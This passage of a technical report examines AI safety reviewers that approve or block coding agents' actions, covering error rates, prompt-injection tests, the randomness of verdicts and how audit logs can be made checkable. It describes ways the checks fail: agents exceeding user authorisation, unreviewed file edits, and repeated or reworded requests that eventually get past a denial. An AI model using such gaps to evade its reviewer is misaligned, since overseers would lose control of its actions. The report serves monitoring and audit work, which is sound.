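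The 17% corresponds to nine misses in only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 cases, which is not a whole number. Anthropic may have averaged several runs of the reviewer over the same cases, but the post does not explain the figure.

Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might also find harder to catch, and the interval does not account for this uncertainty. The false positive rate is based on a much larger sample, but the post does not describe how Anthropic established which of the 10,000 calls were harmless.

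In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated weak evidence as the user's consent. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's prompt but found no version that was better overall. Requiring clearer consent also makes the reviewer block more actions that the user did want.

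OpenAI reported in April that, in a sample from internal work in March, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had themselves approved. The remaining 0.9% approximates a false positive rate, but some of those denials may have been correct, since users may have been wrong to approve the requests.

To measure missed dangers, Trębacz and colleagues mostly used synthetic cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible, a false negative rate of 9.7%. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when destructive deletion and data tampering were included. They explain that the reviewer mainly passed cases it rated as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often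 agreed with it, so part of the measured error reflects disagreement about the labels. They give no sample sizes, so a reader cannot calculate intervals like the one for Anthropic's 17%.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the products. Anthropic's 17% comes from real cases and OpenAI's 9.7% from invented ones, and Anthropic's own reviewer did much better on invented cases than on real ones. The false positive rates are also hard to compare because they depend on which actions are counted. OpenAI's denials amount to 0.9% of the requests that reached the reviewer but only 0.07% of all actions, since most actions stayed inside the sandbox. Anthropic's 0.4% could be comparable to either figure, because it is unclear from the post whether the 10,000 calls include those that the first two tiers would have allowed without review.

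### What a denial is worth when danger is rare

An organisation reading its own log needs to know how likely a denied action is to have been dangerous, which depends on how common dangerous actions are as well as on the reviewer's error rates. Suppose a reviewer with Anthropic's March error rates judges 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 83% of the 10, or about 8, and misses about 2. It also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. The log then contains about 48 denials, of which about one in six was correct.

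| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of denials that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic added a second stage even though it increases misses. With 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, the first stage alone would catch about 9 and block about 849 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its denials would be correct. The second stage removes about 809 of those false blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on how much harm a miss can do, since a false block usually leads to one retry but a missed action could delete a production database.

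An allow is also informative. For an action in the middle row, the chance of being dangerous falls by a factor of about six, from 1 in 1,000 before the review to about 1 in 5,900 after an allow. But most of the confidence that an allowed action was safe comes from dangerous actions being rare.

Counts of denials are poor evidence that a reviewer is useful. Anthropic reported in August that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and called this evidence that the reviewer was doing real work. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. The seven denials in the OpenAI snapshot are similarly ambiguous, because a reviewer that denies 0.9% of the requests users would approve would produce six or seven denials in 720 such requests. Somebody has to examine the denied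 actions to find out which denials were correct.

### Tests by outside groups

The highest published miss rate comes from an independent test in April 2026. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in managing software systems. In each, the user's aim was clear, but the request did not specify which items it covered, how much damage a mistake could do or how risky the work was. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 74% to 87%).

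The tiers caused part of the failure. Of the 253 changes, 93 were file edits inside the project folder, which the second tier allows without review. The other 160 reached the reviewer, which missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. These percentages fit a total of 142 dangerous changes, of which 51 never reached the reviewer and 64 reached it and passed, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed more than a third of the dangerous changes. The problem was worst in clean-up tasks, where agents without the usual command-line tool instead edited the files that record a system's state, with much the same effect.

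Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. However, they describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, when it comes from the 52 selected cases. In both results, the reviewer's weak point is deciding how far a user's consent extends. The 81% is not a sound estimate for ordinary work or for the current product, whose default reviewer is now a newer model, Sonnet 5. The gap in coverage persists, since the November documentation still exempts most edits inside the working folder from review.

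Anthropic's August announcement included results from two outside groups. Anthropic engaged one of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, to test the reviewer with synthetic attacks placed in real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo tested it again. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks had already been shared with Anthropic, so the ones Apollo held back are a better test. On those, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-back attacks, the new one missed about 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic did not report whether the false positive rate rose.

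Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex under prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using product versions available in July.

| Acting model | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

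With the reviewer on, no attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because attacks on the Claude models almost never succeeded without it. If the 0.09% average success rate without the reviewer covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is more informative about Codex, where attacks succeeded about 70% less often in Auto-review mode than with full access. The difference in attack success between the two products when both had a reviewer mostly reflects how well the acting models resist injection unaided.

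Even with no successes in 720 attempts on a model, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario have much in common. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model that was not in the comparison, and attacks aimed at the tested models might do better. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which excluded the safeguards that each company builds into its own connection.

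Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection in coding agents, responded to the announcement by asking for more independent confirmation. The Codex result may have been out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

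## Why the same review can give different verdicts

A published miss rate doesn't show how consistent a reviewer is. If a reviewer with a 17% miss rate always misses the same dangerous actions, repeating a review gives the same verdict. If it instead misses each dangerous action about one time in six, repeated reviews of the same action will often give different verdicts.

Verdicts vary because models choose words at random, because rounding in the arithmetic depends on what else the server is processing, and because providers change and withdraw models. An organisation can often switch off the random choice with a setting, but it usually depends on the provider to control the other two causes.

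### Random choice of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently between runs, describes the steps. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks the next token, often by drawing at random according to those probabilities.

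Suppose a reviewer answers with a single token, and only "allow" and "deny" score high enough to matter. If the score for "allow" is 0.4 higher, its probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60.

This reviewer allows the action about six times in ten, as in Cursor's borderline case. The scores are the same on every call, so the verdicts differ only because each one is drawn at random.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap of 0.4 becomes 4 and the probability of "allow" rises to 0.98. At zero, the decoder takes the token with the highest score.

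A reviewer that reasons in writing has more opportunities to diverge than one that answers in a single token, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument and then a different verdict. In Claude Code, this applies only to the second stage of the review.

The decoder's draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable, but only if the model, its input and the numerical computation also stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed does not control hidden conditions inside a managed service or keep a database row from changing. A changed row could change the verdict of a reviewer like the one in Codex, which can look things up before it decides.

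### Rounding, and the other requests in the batch

At temperature zero the same input should always give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't. The cause is that computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first addition gives 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 again gives 1000.
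- 1000 + (4 + 4): the small numbers first make 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010.

Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

According to the post, generating text normally involves no step that depends on which of a graphics chip's processing cores finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical. This contradicts the assumption of many engineers that the order of addition changes because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive.

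To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with how busy the server is. Its routines split long sums differently for small and large batches, so the same request can involve a different order of additions at busy and quiet times. The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests would give the same outputs, but a single user can't control the other requests.

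Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model running at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman in 1,000 separate runs. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

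Rounding changes the chosen token only when the top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. In one test, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Processing the text alone a second time changed nothing.

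*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities over 50 runs, using four models and four kinds of chip. Rounding changed a token's probability most when that probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when it was close to 0 or 1. The paper attributes this to softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only about 0.001.

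Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could show how sensitive an answer is to rounding. This would suit a reviewer that answers in one token. It would work less well for a reviewer that reasons first, if someone checked only the probabilities for the final verdict. By then the reasoning may have made one verdict nearly certain, even though a different word earlier could have led to the other.

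A team that tests its reviewer at only one input length could also wrongly conclude that the reviewer is perfectly repeatable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no rounding differences with inputs of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, but with inputs of 384 tokens they found differences at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16.

### Changes to the model or the prompt

Providers also change their reviewers between calls. Anthropic disclosed that it had changed the model in Claude Code's reviewer, and OpenAI disclosed its new instructions for Auto-review, but customers may not see other changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, notes that a provider can alter how it runs a model without changing the version name it reports. Two log entries with the same version name may therefore come from slightly different systems.

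A new version of the reviewing model can change both the verdicts and how stable they are. When Ayyagari used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then Sonnet 4.6 to rank the same ten models, the two versions ordered about 5 of the 45 pairs differently. The newer version gave contradictory verdicts less often on one set of questions (3.6% versus 5.2%) and more often on another (14.7% versus 12.2%).

Rewording the instructions can also change the verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two judges a second version of their prompt and tested both versions on ten questions, with 20 runs each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of those changes may be chance, because when a judge is evenly split on a question, the majority over 20 runs can go either way.

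A review cannot be repeated once the provider has retired the model that produced it. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. An organisation can avoid this by using a model whose files it holds, provided it also keeps the software and hardware needed to run it.

### How often verdicts flip

Ayyagari measured how much variation remains at temperature zero. Four judges compared pairs of answers to the same question and said which was better, or called a tie. Each judge saw each pair ten times, with the answers held fixed. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced these results:

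| Question set | Comparisons | Two runs disagreed | Verdict ever changed in ten runs | Two runs disagreed, where it ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 5,000 | 4.9% | 12.5% | 39.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 8,050 | 5.3% | 13.5% | 39.1% |

The overall flip rate is the product of the last two columns (0.125 × 0.396 ≈ 0.049). The 5% average therefore combines a large group of comparisons on which the judge never changed its verdict with a small group on which its verdict was close to random. The four judges differed mainly in the size of that small group. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped on 9.7% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons.

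These rates may be too low, because the platform could have returned some stored answers instead of computing new ones. Differences in this caching could also explain part of the gap between the judges. Ayyagari did not test the causes, but names the batch effect and hardware changes as likely ones. Another is the design of models that send each token to only a few of their internal sub-networks, because the choice of sub-networks can depend on the other requests in the batch.

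Flips had little effect on the rankings Ayyagari studied. Gemini's rankings had the same top five models in all ten runs, because errors in individual comparisons largely cancel out over hundreds of them. Errors don't cancel out this way when a reviewer judges agent actions, because each verdict releases or stops a particular action.

Two studies from June 2026 also repeated judgments. Yagubyan put 29 questions to two small OpenAI judges 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict. At temperature zero, this fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. These percentages are not directly comparable with Ayyagari's, which count disagreements between two runs. Yagubyan also varied the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the apparent randomness may be a preference for whichever answer came first.

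*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero and, to measure consistency, ran each item three to five times. Some judges scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, which measures how well a judge agrees with itself, with 1 being perfect. The paper also cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of 1.

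All of these studies concern judgments of text, usually a choice between two answers of similar quality. A reviewer of actions probably sees mostly easy requests, so its average flip rate could be well below 5%, but the few unclear requests are also where a wrong verdict is most likely. Cursor's six-to-four case shows that a reviewer can give different verdicts on the same action, but one example can't show how often this happens.

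### The arithmetic of disagreement and voting

Suppose a reviewer denies a particular action with probability p, and its calls are independent. Two calls disagree if one denies and the other allows, which can happen in two ways:

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.2 this is 32%. It reaches its maximum of 50% when p = 0.5.

The formula applies to one action at a time, so an overall denial rate does not determine the flip rate. A reviewer that denies 20% of all actions might deny the same 20% every time, in which case its verdicts would never change. If it instead denied each action with probability 0.2, two reviews of the same action would disagree 32% of the time.

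An organisation can reduce the variation by calling the reviewer several times and taking the majority verdict. If each call has a 20% chance of returning a denial (p = 0.2), the chance that at least three of five calls do so is 5.8%. Two separate votes of five therefore disagree in about 11% of cases (2 × 0.058 × 0.942).

| Chance that one call denies | Two single calls disagree | Majority of five denies | Two majorities of five disagree |
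|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 32% | 5.8% | 11% |
| 40% | 48% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least on the questions where the reviewer's verdicts vary most. In Yagubyan's data, a single call matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 votes. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. Each additional vote also requires another model call, which the agent may have to wait for.

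A majority vote makes the reviewer's more likely verdict even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If the action in the 20% row is harmless, taking the majority of five calls cuts wrongful denials from 20% to 5.8%. If the action is dangerous, the same vote raises the chance of missing it from 80% to 94%.

A stricter rule would deny the action if any of the five calls denied it. This would catch the same dangerous action 67% of the time, but two votes under this rule would disagree 44% of the time, more often than two single calls would. The rule would also produce more false alarms, blocking a harmless action about 2% of the time if a single call blocks it 0.4% of the time.

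### Asking again until the answer is yes

Because verdicts vary, an agent that repeats a denied request may eventually get it allowed. If each call independently denies the request with probability d, the chance of at least one allow in k calls is 1 − dᵏ. With d = 0.9, that chance passes 50% at the seventh request and 90% at the twenty-second. A program that automatically retries after every failure has the same effect, even if the agent isn't trying to get around the reviewer.

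Setting the temperature to zero reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Judging by Ayyagari's results, most repeated requests would get the same answer each time, though the answers to borderline requests could still change.

If the engine reuses its stored verdict when a request is repeated, twenty-two identical requests are no more likely to succeed than one. But a slightly different command counts as a new action and gets a new review, so stored verdicts work best with a limit on total denials per task.

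### Making the computation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, to combine 1,000 stored values, an ordinary routine might split them into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer pieces when it is busy. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter piece at the end.

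The fixed order prevents the server from choosing the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the approach in the same month.

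*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% less text per second than the normal mode. The mode applies to a whole batch, so when one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, the batch's speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative applies only to the requests that need it:

1. The server generates tokens in the ordinary way, batching the request with whatever else is waiting.
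2. After a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, the same model processes that stretch again in a pass whose size never changes, so its additions always follow the same order.
3. The server keeps the tokens on which both passes agree. At the first disagreement it takes the token from the fixed pass, discards everything after it and continues from there.

The server releases only tokens that have passed this check. It also replaces the intermediate results of the ordinary pass with those of the fixed pass, so earlier rounding differences cannot affect later tokens.

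Disagreements are rare enough to make this practical. In the worst workload that Gond and colleagues tried, every request required a repeatable answer. The server went back to recompute tokens less than once per request on average, and recomputed about 11% of the tokens overall. When only one of the eleven requests in a batch required a repeatable answer, the batch ran at 911 tokens per second. An organisation could therefore make its review calls repeatable while the acting agent runs at nearly full speed on the same server.

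A one-token verdict would not need LLM-42's checking loop, because the first token of an answer comes directly from processing the prompt, and LLM-42 avoids arbitrary batching in that step for such a request. The tests used a single model with 8 billion parameters, so the overhead may differ for the much larger models that companies use as reviewers.

Neither method requires temperature zero. Gond and colleagues use SGLang's sampler, which derives its random choices from a seed so that the same input and seed always produce the same token. A reviewer could then sample at a normal temperature and still give repeatable verdicts if someone records the seed.

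Another option is to use more precise arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens in 32,640 steps when their small model used 32-bit numbers, compared with 320 in a common 16-bit format. They estimate that the 32-bit format needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

They also tried to reduce near-ties by changing the model itself. During training, they added a penalty whenever its top two scores were closer together than a set margin. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. With smaller margins, accuracy fell less, by as little as 1.3 points, but more answers changed.

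Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say that this cannot guarantee determinism, because the remaining near-ties are as easy to flip as before. The benefit also largely disappeared on other kinds of text, and they trained only models with up to about half a billion parameters. A further drawback for a reviewer is that the penalty rewards the model for committing to whichever token it already prefers, whether or not that token is right.

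All of these methods except voting and stored verdicts require control over how the model runs or was trained, so an organisation that uses a hosted reviewer depends on the provider to offer them. Even a batch-invariant system may give a different result on another type of chip or software version, so a routine upgrade can end repeatability.

### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

A judge can be both consistent and biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges with test-retest reliability above 0.95 that strongly favoured an answer because of its position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a position bias of 0.192, meaning that one position won about 69% of the time where an unbiased judge would have split evenly. A reviewer that sees only one proposed action can't have this bias, but it can have other stable errors. If it always interprets "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, rerunning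 the review will repeat the mistake.

A judge that gives the same verdict every time on identical input may also change it when the wording changes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on whether a chatbot's answers were safe, first in the original language and then translated into five others. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages about 94% of the time for overtly harmful subjects such as violence, but about 80% of the time for a set that included advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so random sampling may explain some of the mismatches, and the translations may have altered some answers.

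Claude Haiku 4.5 is also the judge that changed its verdict on only 0.13% of identical comparisons in Ayyagari's study. The tasks and settings differ too much to compare the two results directly, but they are consistent with a model that is very stable on a fixed text and much less stable when the wording changes. Such a reviewer could always deny one command but always allow a differently worded one with the same effect.

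## What the record must hold and what an auditor can check

Suppose an agent emailed a customer list to an outside address, and the log contains a reviewer's "allow" verdict for that email. An auditor may ask whether the engine applied the verdict correctly, whether the model named in the log produced it, and whether it was the right verdict. These questions need different evidence, and much of that evidence exists only if the engine saved it at the time of the review.

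### The fields of a review entry

A useful entry for one review contains at least:

- the exact input the reviewer received;
- the versions of the reviewer's instructions and of the policy it applied;
- the model's version and the settings the engine actually sent, with the seed if there was one;
- the model's raw output, before any software interpreted it;
- the verdict the engine read from that output;
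- a cryptographic fingerprint of the proposed action;
- the outcome, including any error, retry or human override.

The record must include the input the reviewer received, because a log of the agent's steps is not a substitute. For example, Claude Code's reviewer never receives tool outputs, and a user's instruction "don't push" may have been lost when the product condensed the conversation. An auditor can tell whether the reviewer saw that instruction only from the stored input. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which methods for condensing conversations kept on average only 17% of the users' constraints.

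Saving every input in full wastes space, because each one repeats most of the one before. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and a reviewer reads the whole path at each of 100 steps, the inputs add up to about 5 million tokens, but the path itself contains only 100,000. The engine can instead store each piece of text once and list in each entry which pieces the reviewer received and in what order.

A log can contain wrong settings and verdicts even when nobody has tampered with it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks and found both problems. The logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the software had never sent a temperature, so those models ran at the provider's default. When the software could not find a permitted decision in a model's answer, it logged a default label that looked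 the same as a real decision. In a review log, the same fault would make an unreadable answer look like a considered denial.

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose one record format for every point at which an agent system moves information. Such points include reading a web page into the model's context, replacing old messages with a summary, taking an action and undoing one. Each record has six groups of fields:

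1. the type of transfer, the time, the position in the run and a hash of the previous record;
2. who or what acted and on what authority, including how many times the agent has already used a given approval;
3. identifiers, hashes and sensitivity labels for the input;
4. the same for the output, with pointers to the full prompt and answer of any model that checked it;
5. the checks that ran and their results, each marked as deterministic or model-based;
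6. for actions and reversals, identifiers of the saved states involved.

The mark in the fifth group tells the auditor which checks she can recompute and which she can only inspect or sample again.

The two authors tested the format on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. With a log of tool calls alone, a monitor detected 16.7% of the faults. With the new records, it detected 91.7% using deterministic checks and 98.3% when model-based checks were added, with no false alarms. The model-based checks caught 8 more faults, in which a summary had paraphrased away a user's constraint. The authors planted the kinds of fault that their format covers, so the test shows that the records hold the necessary fields, but not how many faults a monitor would catch in practice. The records averaged 524 bytes each, excluding the full texts they point to.

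### Rules that the record cannot decide

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identify three possible results of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log lacks the information to decide. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains.

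Suppose a rule requires every external email to have an allow decision issued under version 12 or later of the policy. If the review entries omit the policy version, the auditor can't tell whether any given email complied. Adding the field now makes the rule checkable only for future emails.

An auditor who treats undecidable cases as violations will raise many false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that ran a rule-based monitor over existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. Treating undecidable cases as compliant would instead hide real violations, so an audit report should count these cases separately.

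Missing events cause a similar problem. If the log contains no review of an email, either no review happened or the engine failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be needed to distinguish the two cases. An engine could write one entry when it sends a request to the reviewer and another when the answer arrives, so that a lost answer would leave a request entry with no matching answer entry.

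The log should also record each earlier attempt. If a reviewer blocks an agent's email and then allows a reworded version, the agent may have fixed the problem or may have found wording that hid it. If the log holds only the final approval, an auditor can't distinguish either case from an email that was approved on the first attempt.

### What a hash chain protects

A hash function turns a piece of data into a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

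hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 40 from deny to allow, the entry no longer matches its hash, and correcting the hash breaks the link to entry 41. The auditor finds the change by recomputing the chain from the start.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist alteration, from weakest to strongest: logs with no protection, logs that only allow additions, hash-chained logs, and logs with digital signatures, which outsiders can verify for themselves. The protection adds little delay. In tests of Aegis, a program that checks agents' tool calls and writes signed, hash-chained records, the whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

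However, someone who controls the entire store can change entry 40 and recompute every later hash, producing a chain that passes every check. Signatures do not prevent this if the same person holds the signing key. Shah and Kathrotia exclude such an operator from their threat model. The usual defence is to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. If a company does this every hour, it cannot rewrite anything older than the last deposit without detection. The deposits also make it possible to detect the removal of entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

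A chain cannot show that an entry was true when the engine wrote it, or that the engine recorded everything. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) makes the same point about signatures. In the system it describes, an agent can act only when outside services have signed statements that the preconditions hold, such as that a software build passed its tests. The signature establishes which service made the statement, but the service may still be wrong. Likewise, signing a verdict that allows an action links the verdict to whoever holds the key, which may be the engine's operator rather than the company that runs the model.

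### Sensitive data in the log

The reviewer's input is the most useful field for an auditor and often the most sensitive. It can contain customer records, private messages, source code and passwords that the acting agent came across. A reviewer that opens files before deciding adds their contents to the log, even if the acting agent never read them.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping full texts in an encrypted or access-controlled store and only hashes and labels in the log. They suggest protecting identifiers with keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. An ordinary hash gives a phone number little protection, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match.

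This separation also lets an organisation delete a text without breaking the chain, since the chain covers only the text's hash. The auditor can then still check whether a surviving copy is genuine, but without one she cannot read what the reviewer saw or run the review again. If the agent has saved part of a conversation to its long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia want the original kept for as long as the memory exists, which may conflict with a request to delete it.

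If names are redacted only from the stored copy, the auditor would rerun the reviewer on a different text from the one it judged, and a change of wording can change the verdict. If the reviewer can judge the action without the names, the engine can remove them before the review, so that the stored text is the same as the one the reviewer judged.

### Replaying the engine's decision

Replay tests whether the engine followed its rules, given the verdict it received. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes an agent system, ActiveGraph, that can reconstruct any run from its log without calling a model. During an audit it would work like this:

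1. The system reads the log from the beginning and rebuilds the state of the run.
2. At each model call, it computes a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the available tools and the required output format.
3. It looks up that hash and returns the stored response.
4. It compares each event it produces with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference.

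Suppose the log contains a deny followed by an entry that the email was sent. The replay applies the rules to the stored deny and gets a block, so it raises an error at the sent-email entry. It would also detect an engine that let an action through after a timeout when the rules required a pause.

The system makes the comparison in step 4 only in strict mode. In permissive mode, the default when loading a run, it sends any request with no matching hash to the model as a new call. This helps a developer see the effect of an edited prompt, but in an audit it would replace the historical verdict with a new one.

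An engine that takes a majority of five verdicts sends the same request five times, so all five responses have the same request hash, even if three allow the action and two deny it. A lookup in the review log must therefore use each call's position in the log as well as the hash.

Nakajima's demonstration run has 671 events, including 103 model calls, and replaying it gives identical results every time because the model's responses are stored. He notes that this determinism applies to replaying an existing log, not to running the agent. His logs also label requests made at temperature zero as "deterministic", which an auditor should read as a record of the setting, not a guarantee that the model would give the same response again.

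Replay cannot expose a forged allow decision, because the system takes stored responses as given. It also cannot establish what happened outside the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that can stop an action from an advisory one, which may record a rejection while the action remains possible by another route. An auditor needs the mail server's records to find out whether a blocked email was sent anyway.

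### Rerunning the reviewer

The model named in the log may not be the one that produced the verdict. *One Token Is Enough (2026)* cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with those of the developer's own version. A provider saves money by serving a smaller or more heavily compressed model under the same name.

An auditor can test a record directly by sending the stored input to the named model again. If the whole computation is repeatable, one rerun is enough. *EigenAI (2026)* describes a service in which the same model, type of chip, prompt, seed and settings always give an identical output, so a dispute can be settled by checking whether two outputs are equal. Without that guarantee, the outputs may differ even when the record is honest. In *Seal, Then Sample (2026)*, the same model with the same seed and input reproduced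 its earlier output exactly in 16 of 20 repeats.

Most auditors will therefore need many reruns and some statistics. Suppose the log records an allow and the auditor reruns the review 20 times. If all 20 reruns also allow, the reviewer might still sometimes deny the action. With a chance p of denial on each call, the chance of seeing 20 allows is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

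If 20 reruns produce no denials, the auditor can rule out only a denial rate above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 reruns without a denial, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Now suppose that 14 of the 20 reruns deny. The estimated chance of an allow is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 54%. The recorded allow was the less likely result, but such results are common in a log with many borderline reviews, so this one is poor evidence of forgery. Say the auditor initially put the chance that someone had changed a deny to an allow at one in 1,000. A changed entry would certainly show an allow, while an unaltered one would show it 30% of the time. Her reruns therefore raise the odds of forgery by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, to roughly one in 300.

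Checking many entries together can reveal discrepancies that a single entry cannot. The auditor could pick 100 borderline reviews without looking at their recorded verdicts and rerun each one. If the reruns allow the action 30% of the time on average, an honest log should contain about 30 allows, and almost certainly between 16 and 44. A count of 60 would mean that something differs between the log and the reruns, which could be due to tampering, a changed model or an incomplete record of the input.

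All these calculations assume that the reruns are independent. If the provider returns a stored answer each time, 20 reruns give no more information than one. The number of reruns also affects how consistent a reviewer appears. Khatchadourian gives the example of a model that returns one label 90% of the time and a different label 10% of the time. Its answers all agree in 73% of cases with three runs per case, but in only 43% with eight.

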